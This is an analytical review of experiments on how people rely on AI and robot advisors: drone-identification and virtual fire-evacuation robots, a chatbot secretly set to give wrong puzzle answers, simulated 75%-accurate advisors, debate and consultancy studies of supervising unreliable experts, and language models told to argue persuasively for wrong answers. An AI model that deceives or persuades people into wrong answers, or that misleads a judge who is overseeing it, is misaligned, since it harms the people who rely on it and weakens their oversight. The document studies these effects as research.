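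The students' first answers were 72.1% accurate, and their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These drops apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. Agreement changed almost nothing, so the loss over all twelve trials would be about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

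Accuracy can fall below chance because a random advisor's disagreement is a poor reason to switch answers. If a person is right 72% of the time and the robot disagrees without regard to the truth, the robot is right in only the 28% of disagreements where the person was wrong, so participants would have done best to ignore it.

Participants could not know that, however, and it makes sense to switch to a robot's answer if the robot seems more accurate than you are. On a five-point scale of ability at this task, the online participants gave the robot an average of 3.78 and themselves 2.85. People also switched mostly when they were unsure. Students who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched.

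Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from so much disagreement that the robot was faulty. But twelve trials give weak evidence of this. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time and advises someone who is right 72% of the time. They will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

chance of disagreement = (0.9 × 0.28) + (0.1 × 0.72) = 0.32

That is about four disagreements in twelve trials, and a good robot would disagree six or more times in about one run out of six. A participant who counted six disagreements could not conclude much from them, particularly without knowing their own accuracy.

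Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. The researchers take this as a sign that people switched because they thought the robot was competent, not merely to conform. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to make sense of having followed it. The robot's appearance mattered little. The students followed a life-sized humanoid no more than they followed its projected image. Online, people reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box.

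The researchers acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and they recommend studies with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. Their results are better evidence of how people make judgements from uncertain memory when they get a second opinion from a machine they assume is good at the task.

### A lost robot in an emergency

The film and drone experiments gave participants almost no way to learn that the advisor was bad. In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, participants saw a robot advisor make mistakes. Nearly three in five then followed it into danger, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) gives the details of the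 study.

About 300 students put on headsets and entered a detailed digital copy of the laboratory they were sitting in. A robot guided them through a building and took two wrong turns, admitting the mistake each time. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. The researchers used a heater and a scent device around the participant's neck to produce the warmth and smell of a fire, and they played screams and breaking glass they had recorded for the shooting.

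The robot announced an emergency and asked the participant to follow it. Of those asked, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a less humanlike one, a much larger gap than in the drone experiment. When the robot powered down instead, every participant immediately escaped or hid.

Participants may have followed the robot because they thought the simulation required it. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, an earlier account of the shooting scenario by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes how the researchers tried to rule this out. They presented the study as a test of robot guides for proposed campus buildings and warned participants that life-threatening emergencies might occur. In the first building, the robot reminded participants that they could go anywhere, let them explore for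 two minutes and asked them to lead the way out by any exit. It also told them they could use any visible exit at any time.

When the robot was powered down, everyone found safety without guidance, so participants who followed the active robot can't have done so merely because they failed to notice the danger or didn't know how to escape. The comparison is a weaker test of whether they felt at risk, because a student in a headset knows that the fire can't burn them and may follow the robot out of curiosity or because it has guided them since the study began. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues were working on this problem with a full-body suit that uses electrical stimulation to make virtual injuries hurt.

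The robot's record was also better than its two wrong turns suggest. In the earlier account, it had already led a tour of the first building without incident, so participants had seen a guide that was usually competent and admitted its errors. That may have made them trust it more. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it made an obvious mistake and reacted with humanlike expressions than when it made no mistake and stayed neutral.

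The timing of a robot's mistakes may matter more than their number. In 2016 the Georgia Tech Research Institute announced a similar experiment with a physical robot, in which people again followed directions that would have been dangerous in a real emergency. They began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the simulated emergency. Alan Wagner, who worked on that experiment and later on the virtual-reality set-up, thought people believed that such robots "know more about the world than they really do". Participants may not have seen a wrong turn on a quiet tour as relevant to whether the robot knew the way out of a fire.

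Each participant went through only one emergency, so 59% is the share of people who followed a single bad instruction. Responses to good and bad emergency guidance can't be compared, because the robot gave no good guidance once the emergency had begun. According to UC Merced, more than half of the participants in another study from the same laboratory delayed their evacuation because the robot told them to stay.

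### The same behaviour with a better advisor

None of these researchers gave participants a record of accuracy that justified relying on the advisor for the decision in question. Participants often relied on it anyway, which is evidence against any theory that people accept an AI's answers only after seeing evidence that it is accurate. The advisor does not have to be realistic to test such a theory, as Mook argued about artificial experiments in general. Participants had no such evidence, only an expectation that AI is good at this sort of task. That expectation was false in these experiments, but it may be true of the systems they use at home.

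The results can't show how often users of those systems are misled, because that also depends on how often the systems are wrong. The film experiments included too little correct advice to test whether people accept it more readily than wrong advice.

Nor can the results settle whether access to AI does more harm than good, because the answer depends on the advisor's accuracy even if people behave in exactly the same way. Correct answers in the film experiments fell to a third of their former level. That is what would happen if people followed always-wrong advice on two-thirds of the questions and did as well as people without AI on the rest. If they treated an advisor that was right on five questions out of six in the same way, the result would be:

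share correct = (2/3 × 5/6) + (1/3 × 0.275) = 0.65

People would get 65% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% without AI. By the same arithmetic, any advisor that was right on more than 27.5% of these questions would have raised their score.

The drone experiment gives a similar result. Suppose the students, who were 72% accurate alone, had a robot that was 90% accurate and still reversed their answer in 58.3% of disagreements, whether or not the robot was right. The robot would correctly contradict them in 25% of trials and wrongly contradict them in 7%. Their accuracy would rise by 0.583 × (25 − 7), or about 10 percentage points, to roughly 83%. They would have reached 90% by always siding with the robot, so the reversal rate that counts as overtrust with a random robot would be too cautious with this one.

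Both calculations assume that people would treat a better advisor exactly as they treated a bad one, which these experiments did not test. Repeating the film experiments with GPT-5.5 as the advisor could test this. Participants would get good advice on five of the questions, and the researchers could see whether anyone still said "I don't know" when asked about the vehicle in the Italian comedy, the one detail GPT-5.5 got wrong.

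## Experiments in which a quarter to a half of the answers are wrong

When an advisor gives both right and wrong answers, researchers can compare how people respond to each. Shaw and Nave used a chatbot that was right about half the time. Many other researchers simulate an advisor that is right about 75% of the time, a figure they often take from earlier studies. In experiments on how people might supervise AI, an expert argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

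### A chatbot that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave gave each participant seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In their first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had the secretly instructed chatbot next to each puzzle. The second group could ask it anything or ignore it.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Counting the puzzles on which they never consulted it, those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

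The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. They got most of the puzzles wrong on their own, so they had more to gain from correct advice than to lose from wrong advice. The later experiments gave similar results, except when people received payment and feedback.

| Experiment and group | Solved alone | Solved with chatbot available | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
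|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 51% | 93% | 80% |
| 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 80% | 75% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% | 67% | 72% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% | 88% | 80% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% | 92% | 58% |

Shaw and Nave also pooled the experiments and write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right. That figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model. In the first experiment, people solved a little over twice as many puzzles when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

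### What "four out of five" means

The 79.8% applies only to puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. People asked for its answer and adopted it on 42% (0.528 × 0.798) of all the puzzles it got wrong.

People also chose whether to consult the AI. In the second experiment, those who consulted it at least twice trusted AI more, and enjoyed effortful thinking less, than the rest. The 79.8% may therefore overestimate what would happen if everyone saw the wrong answer automatically.

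Following the chatbot did not always change a person's answer, either. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw explains that people working alone generally give either the correct answer or the intuitive one. The chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so it often matched what people would have said anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect answers before giving the advice, so they can't tell which people changed theirs.

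Because chance decided who had the chatbot, it is still possible to estimate how many correct answers its mistakes cost. Its wrong answers lowered the share of puzzles solved from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the chatbot made no difference to people who left it alone, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they consulted it:

correct answers lost per wrong consultation = (0.458 − 0.315) / 0.528 = 0.27

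For every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, people adopted it about 80 times but lost only about 27 correct answers. In most of the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong without help. By the same calculation, correct advice gained them about 46 correct answers per 100 consultations. The assumption behind both figures is plausible, since people who rarely used the chatbot in the second experiment did about as well as people without it.

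Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports a rise in accuracy of 25 percentage points and a fall of 15 when participants consulted the AI. But those figures cover everyone who had access to the AI, whether or not they consulted it, so they understate how much consulting it helped or hurt.

Other experiments also have difficulty separating the advice's effect from mistakes people would have made anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counts people as over-relying whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong and they were wrong too. By that measure, tutors who saw the AI's label without an explanation over-relied 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. A control group that saw no suggestions was wrong significantly less often on the same questions, which shows that the suggestions misled people. But the control group also made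 some mistakes, so the AI did not cause all of the errors counted as over-reliance.

A wrong answer that confirms someone's own mistake can still do harm by making them more certain of it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, a larger difference than the one in accuracy. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after each puzzle, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

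### Why people trusted the chatbot

Current language models answer puzzles like these correctly. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, unlike earlier models, mostly avoided the traps in such questions. Shaw and Nave's chatbot ran on a later model and gave the tempting answers only because the researchers instructed it to. Participants who expected ChatGPT to solve a short arithmetic puzzle were therefore right about the ordinary product, but the experiment used an altered version.

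Participants also had little opportunity to find out how often the chatbot was wrong. A typical participant in the first experiment consulted it on about half of the seven puzzles, saw fewer than two wrong answers, and received no feedback on them. Much of what the experiment measured was probably trust that people had formed by using a much better system, so the results are more relevant to accurate systems than the chatbot's 50% accuracy suggests. The mistakes are less realistic, since a current model is unlikely to give a wrong answer to a puzzle that a person can check in a minute.

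### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which they had to solve alone. About half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered the share of puzzles solved by roughly the same amount with and without the chatbot, and barely changed how often people followed wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People with unlimited time and no chatbot solved 47%. People in a hurry therefore benefit from the AI only if it is right often enough, and they have less time to check whether it is.

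The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

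The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Feedback may have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes, or that the puzzles were traps. The share of puzzles that people solved alone also rose, from 42% to 64%, so some of the improvement must have come from recognizing the traps or from the money. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, payment without feedback produced only small gains in accuracy among people with AI advice.

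People with payment and feedback accepted wrong advice less often, but it did not clearly reduce their accuracy by less than it did in the other group. They solved 64% of the puzzles alone and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of 19 percentage points. The other group lost 12 points. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone. But the loss might grow even as people become more careful, because people who know more of the answers have more correct answers to lose to bad advice.

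### An advisor that is right three times in four

Few systems that people choose to use are wrong half the time. An advisor with 75% accuracy seems more realistic and still makes enough errors for a short experiment.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gives an unusually clear reason for its error rate. The researchers simulated a system that recommended treatments in medical emergencies, and each participant worked through 12 patient descriptions. The researchers wanted enough incorrect recommendations to measure overreliance, but not so many that participants would distrust the system. They chose 75% accuracy, which earlier studies had used, and placed the errors on treatments that a statistical model rated as borderline. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

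This reasoning assumes that participants would notice if the advisor were much worse. But Shaw and Nave's participants kept following a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and those in the film experiments usually followed one that was almost always wrong. People lose trust sooner when they can recognise the errors, so 75% accuracy is not a natural threshold for trust. Professionals might notice an advisor's faults at 75% accuracy, while people with no relevant knowledge might miss them at 50%.

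*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people wearing augmented-reality headsets chose which of four coffee machines in a large building would get them a coffee soonest, given the walk and the queue. The researchers simulated an AI with an average accuracy of 0.75 "to ensure controlled experimentation". That explains why they simulated the AI, but not why they chose 0.75, since any other fixed accuracy would have given them the same control. They also cited earlier studies as precedents, including *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

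Their 0.75 was also an average score. In every eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times (1 point each), a middling one twice (0.5 points each) and the worst one once (0 points), so 62.5% of its suggestions were correct. Advisors reported as 75% accurate in two different experiments may therefore err at quite different rates.

Whether an advisor is worth following also depends on how well people do without it. Liu and colleagues' participants had a median score of 0.88 alone when they used a flat map, well above the AI's 0.75. With a view that let them see through the walls, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.70 with the AI's help. The researchers found more overreliance with the see-through view, but accepting every suggestion would have raised those participants' scores to about 0.75. It would have lowered scores with the map. Some of the extra acceptance may have been a sensible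 response to a view that was hard to read.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used real answers from a language model, GPT-5.1, which judged whether used cars were overpriced. The researchers selected three correct answers for every wrong one. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those rejections were of correct advice:

| | Share of all trials |
|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 54.2% |
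| Rejected correct advice | 20.8% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 15.3% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 9.7% |

Participants accepted 61% of the wrong advice (overreliance, 15.3 out of 25) and rejected 28% of the correct advice (underreliance, 20.8 out of 75). Even so, they made more mistakes by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, because there was three times as much correct advice. They made the right decision in about 64% of trials and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

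Some participants saw separate judgements based on the car's photographs and its specifications. The researchers kept the overall advice 75% accurate whether or not these judgements agreed, less for realism than to test how people responded to agreement that carried no information. When the judgements agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and people reassured by agreement would then be using a valid clue. Controlling an advisor's errors this closely can remove the clues that people would otherwise use to find them.

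Some simulated advisors do show participants which answers are most likely to be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the researchers drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% for each question, showed it to the participant, and made the advisor right with that probability. The advisor's accuracy averaged 72.5%, close to the usual figure. A second, overconfident version was right about 65% of the time, less often than its displayed confidence implied.

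Such information can matter more than a difference in accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four advisors with 66% accuracy that differed in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. People's accuracy after advice ranged from 67% with one advisor to 78% with another, and better confidence signals led to better decisions. A fifth advisor was only 55% accurate, but people who used it also improved from 57% to 78%, which they could not have done by copying its answers. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful an advisor is, or how easily people can avoid its mistakes.

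### How reviews treat accuracy

Reviews of this research cover the source of the errors more than their frequency. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and describe how AI error entered each one. The descriptions include "Hallucinated answers interleaved with correct ones" and a model that "occasionally provides incorrect product information", but the list has no column for the error rate. Raees and Papangelis compare their 22 studies by features such as the measures used, the participants' expertise and whether the AI was real or simulated, but the advisor's accuracy is not one of their main dimensions.

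These comparisons therefore leave it unclear how many studies report the advisor's accuracy, let alone justify it, and make it hard to tell whether differences between results come from that accuracy or from something else. The participants' skill also matters, because an advisor that is right 75% of the time is usually worth following for someone who is barely better than chance but may be of little use to a professional. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices.

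### Experts who had to defend a wrong answer

Researchers studying how to supervise AI chose a 50% error rate for a different purpose. They wanted to know how a person could get the truth from an AI that knew more than the person did and might be trying to mislead them. One proposal was debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The researchers compared it with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert.

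*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) tested debate and consultancy with people as the experts. The questions were about stories that the experts could read and the judges could not. In consultancy, the expert had to argue for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates.

Judges who believed every consultant would have scored 50%, so these judges detected some of the false arguments. Their score of 74% means that they accepted at most 52% of the wrong answers, and fewer if they also rejected some correct ones. That is well below the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, even though the consultants were trying to deceive the judges. The judges knew that a consultant might be defending a wrong answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had no reason to suspect the chatbot.

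Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the experts and again assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time. This tested the judge severely, but it was unlike ordinary AI use. A chatbot does not normally argue for a wrong answer half the time, and a user who believed that it did would have little reason to consult it.

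In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added a version called open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. If the expert picks the correct answer 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be right 90% of the time instead of 50%. Trusting the expert is then a good policy, but the judge may also believe it in the 10% of cases where it is wrong. When the experts could choose, judges still accepted wrong answers more often in consultancy than in debate.

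The judges in that study were weaker language models standing in for people, so it provides no direct evidence about human reliance. But open consultancy is closer to how people use AI, because the advisor's accuracy depends on its knowledge and on which answer it picks to defend, rather than on a coin toss by the researchers.

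## Experiments that vary the advisor's accuracy

People might treat a more accurate advisor differently because its record gives them more reason to believe it and because they gain less by checking its answers. Simple arithmetic shows how large both effects could be. A few experiments test for these effects by giving different groups advisors of different accuracy.

### Learning from a record

Suppose a participant starts out believing that an advisor is right 90% of the time. How far a few errors lower that figure depends on how firmly she believes it, which statisticians can express as a number of imaginary past answers. If her belief is worth ten answers, nine of them correct, she adds whatever she sees to that tally:

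expected accuracy = (9 + correct answers seen) / (10 + answers seen)

After ten trials with five errors, she expects the advisor to be right 14 times in 20, or 70%. After ten trials with no errors, she expects 19 in 20, or 95%. Her estimate changes much more after the bad record because she already thought highly of the advisor.

Someone who has used chatbots for years may hold the same belief more firmly. If that belief carries as much weight as 100 past answers, 90 of them correct, then five errors in ten trials lower the accuracy this person expects only from 90% to 95/110, or about 86%. In a short experiment, their reliance would then reflect the systems they used before more than the one in the study.

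The formula counts only the errors that people recognise. Without feedback or knowledge of the subject, a participant may see ten plausible answers, five of them wrong, and raise her estimate to 95%. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found signs of this when people planned events such as a camping trip. The researchers had removed a key step from the AI's plans, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss it. When advice was assigned at random, those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves.

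The formula also weights successes and failures equally, which people may not do. Yin and colleagues cite experiments with a simulated factory inspection system in which the system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Checking an answer takes time, and it helps only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it. For someone who wants to minimise costs, checking pays when:

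(1 − *a*) × chance of catching the error × loss from accepting it > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a person $10, and checking the advisor's answer catches 60% of errors but takes time worth 50 cents. If the advisor is right half the time, a check saves 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 = $3.00 on average, so it is worth making. If the advisor is right 97% of the time, a check saves 0.03 × 0.6 × $10 = 18 cents on average, so it isn't. If a wrong answer would cost $1,000, checking the more accurate advisor would save $18 on average and be worthwhile.

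In the $10 example, the person stops checking once the advisor's accuracy passes about 91.7%, so a small improvement in the advisor can lead the person to accept more errors. At 91% accuracy, the advisor makes 90 errors in 1,000 answers, and the person, who still checks, accepts 36 of them. At 92%, the advisor makes 80 errors, and the person accepts them all because they no longer check.

The person is still better off at 92% accuracy. Errors and checks together cost $860 at 91%, while at 92% there are no checks and errors cost $800. But if someone else bears the losses from errors, such as a patient or an employer, those losses rise from $360 to $800.

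Participants decide whether to check an answer based on how accurate they believe the advisor is, so their checking changes as they learn. A participant who believes the advisor is 90% accurate expects to gain 60 cents by checking, so she checks. After ten correct answers, she raises her estimate to 95%, the expected gain falls to 30 cents, and she stops. She is then less likely to discover an error that would make her start checking again. Research on people who monitor very reliable automation has described the same problem.

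### Advisors with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an advisor's record affects people's later reliance on it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

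The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer in two of those four conversations, so how often it agreed did not reveal how accurate it was. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed their answers.

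| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Persuaded, if advisor had always been right | Persuaded, if right half the time | Persuaded, if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The rates can be compared within each experiment but not across all of them, because the final questions differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers chose a question the participant had felt very unsure about (average confidence was just over 20 out of 100). In Experiment 3, they chose the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the advisor argued against the participant's answer.

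The advisor's record made a large difference to how readily people followed it only when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four about as readily as one that had always been right. Chance could explain the gap in Experiment 3 between 48% for the worse advisor and 38% for the better one. That experiment also assigned feedback at random, so differences between the students in Experiments 1 and 2 cannot explain the effect of feedback.

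Only some of these figures are overreliance rates, because the advisor's final answer was correct for about half the participants in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. In Experiment 1, when the final answer was wrong, it was accepted by 96% of the 24 participants whose advisor had always been right and 71% of the 21 whose advisor had been right half the time. These groups are small. Experiment 3 gives stronger evidence because its final advice was always wrong. A good record, confirmed by feedback, raised overreliance from 21% to 67% among people who had known the right answer.

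In Experiment 1, 61% of people followed an advisor after it had made four errors in a row. Jones and colleagues find this worrying, but it may be less unreasonable than it sounds. Someone whose initial trust was equivalent to having seen the advisor get nine of ten answers right would still expect it to be right 9/14, or 64%, of the time after four errors. Following it makes sense if they think their own answer has only a 50% chance of being right. The researchers estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance because they were unsure of their first answers.

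### Noticing errors without losing trust

Participants without feedback noticed some errors. During the first four conversations in Experiment 2, they changed 83% of the answers the advisor disagreed with when it was always right, and 53% when it was always wrong. They felt sure about these questions, so they had some knowledge to help them resist wrong advice. But when they reached a question they knew little about, they trusted both advisors equally.

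Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, spotting an error and thinking less of the advisor are separate steps, and the learning formula applies only when people take both. An experienced professional could catch many of a system's mistakes in familiar cases and still defer to it in unfamiliar ones.

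Even with feedback, participants could not tell whether the advisor was mistaken or deceptive. On a seven-point scale, those with the always-wrong advisor rated the chance that it had made mistakes at 5.7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. Ratings of the two explanations were also nearly equal in the other groups. The distinction matters because if an advisor keeps making honest mistakes, its next answer is weak evidence, but if it always lies about a question with two options, people should choose the option it doesn't recommend.

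### Whether people gain trust or lose it

Trust in the advisor began high and mostly fell, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, participants changed 83% of the answers the language model disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had any record. When the advisor was another participant with the same instructions, they changed 50%. After the model had given four correct answers, its rate rose only to 90%, an increase that chance could explain.

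However, the model had little room to improve on 83%. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the first answers it argued for were true and only half of the final ones were. Among conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, the model's persuasion rate started at 74%. It rose to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after two errors in four. By that comparison, a perfect record raised people's trust almost as much as two errors lowered it.

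Experiment 3 also suggests that feedback makes an accurate advisor more persuasive. The advisor that had always been right talked 38% of people out of a confident, correct answer when they had received no feedback, and 67% when they had. Feedback protects people from a bad advisor, but it also confirms that they should trust a good one, so they may accept its rare errors more often. Stating the correct answer without any conversation persuaded far fewer people (25% with feedback and a perfect record), so much of the persuasion came from the model's arguments.

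The perfect record is the most relevant to accurate systems. An advisor that is right 90% of the time gets four questions in a row right about 66% of the time (0.9^4), and one that is right 99% of the time does so about 96% of the time. Many users of either advisor would therefore see no errors in the first four questions. But four conversations in one sitting can't show what happens over months, when users of the 90% advisor should meet many more errors. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, and every wrong answer came from a model that was trying to persuade them.

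### A model of effort

The Jones experiments show how people respond to a record of errors, but not whether a better advisor makes them try less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this possible drop in effort mathematically and tested the model on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good or poor after seeing an AI's score, *s*, between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and poor ones low scores, and a precision parameter, *k*, controls how strongly. For a good candidate, the probability density of the score is *k* × *s*^(*k* − 1), and for a poor one it is *k* × (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1). When *k* is 1, every score is equally likely for both, so the AI is useless. As *k* grows, the scores of good candidates crowd towards 1 and those of poor candidates towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that one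 with score *s* is good is:

P(good) = *s*^(*k* − 1) / (*s*^(*k* − 1) + (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1))

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. The recruiter can guarantee a correct decision by spending effort, which reduces the payoff by *C*, an amount between 0 and one half. Otherwise, the recruiter follows the AI and risks a mistake. Effort is worthwhile when P(good) lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, because the AI's score then leaves too much doubt.

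With a useless AI, the recruiter always makes an effort and is always right. With a perfect one, the recruiter never makes an effort and is also always right. All the mistakes happen in between, where the AI is good enough to follow but not good enough to be right every time. Here is what the model implies if half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration:

| AI's accuracy alone | Cases in which the recruiter makes an effort | AI's errors that the recruiter accepts | Recruiter's accuracy with the AI |
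|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 16% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 27% | 95.9% |
| 97% | 5% | 39% | 98.8% |
| 100% | 0% | – | 100% |

The overreliance rate rises steadily with the AI's accuracy, but the recruiter's accuracy falls and then recovers. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't always. If the penalty for effort is 0.3 instead of 0.2, improving the AI from 75% to 85% raises the recruiter's accuracy from 91% to about 93%.

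The model's most questionable assumption is that effort always produces the right answer. This assumption makes ignoring the AI harmless, so a recruiter who underestimates the AI can only improve. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic and argues that the same tension would exist without it, although a useless AI would no longer lead to perfect decisions. But how much the tension matters depends on how good people are at the task. Someone who is right 72% of the time with full effort will often do better by copying an AI that is right 85% of the time, unless they have information the AI lacks.

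### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with mathematical ability above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

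One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The instructions described the AI's accuracy, with the perfect one listed as more than 99% accurate. The 75% and 85% systems were real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, so their errors were natural. Recruiters practised on twelve applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, and then reviewed 32 without feedback. The results below cover those 32 and adjust for differences between the recruiters.

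| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score for accuracy and confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| AI's recommendation followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems "fell asleep at the wheel", and that organisations may get better results from a worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the 75%-accurate system. They also gained less than others from the perfect system because they overrode it more often.

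The evidence for a difference in effort is fairly good. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, though they didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, the study's other measure of effort. Recruiters with the 75% system also spent 10 seconds longer per application than those with no AI, which conflicts with the model's prediction that people make the most effort when they have no useful AI. The gap between the two systems may therefore come from the 75% system making recruiters more diligent than usual, since the 85% system did not clearly make them less diligent.

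The evidence for a difference in accuracy is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that chance could easily explain the gap between 75.4% and 74.4%. Only the score that also counts confidence shows a difference, and that difference is borderline statistically significant. Collins doubts that this result would replicate, although the differences in time might.

Collins also objects that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the 85% system had performed "very well", made "a few" mistakes and left hirers "very pleased", while the 75% system had performed "well", made "some" mistakes and left hirers "pleased". Any of these phrases could have affected how hard people worked, and Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If so, a company could get the same benefit by describing the more accurate AI more modestly, without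 switching to a less accurate one.

The most important objection is that the recruiters would have been right on about 85% of applications, instead of 74%, if they had copied the 85% system every time. Collins therefore argues that for a simple prediction task like this one, a firm should remove the recruiters rather than try to make them more attentive.

Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters followed wrong recommendations, but the other results allow an estimate. Out of 100 decisions with the 85% system, recruiters followed about 67 correct recommendations and 7 wrong ones, and rejected 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. That is an overreliance rate of 48%. Even so, they made more than twice as many mistakes by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, so it is hard to describe them as inattentive.

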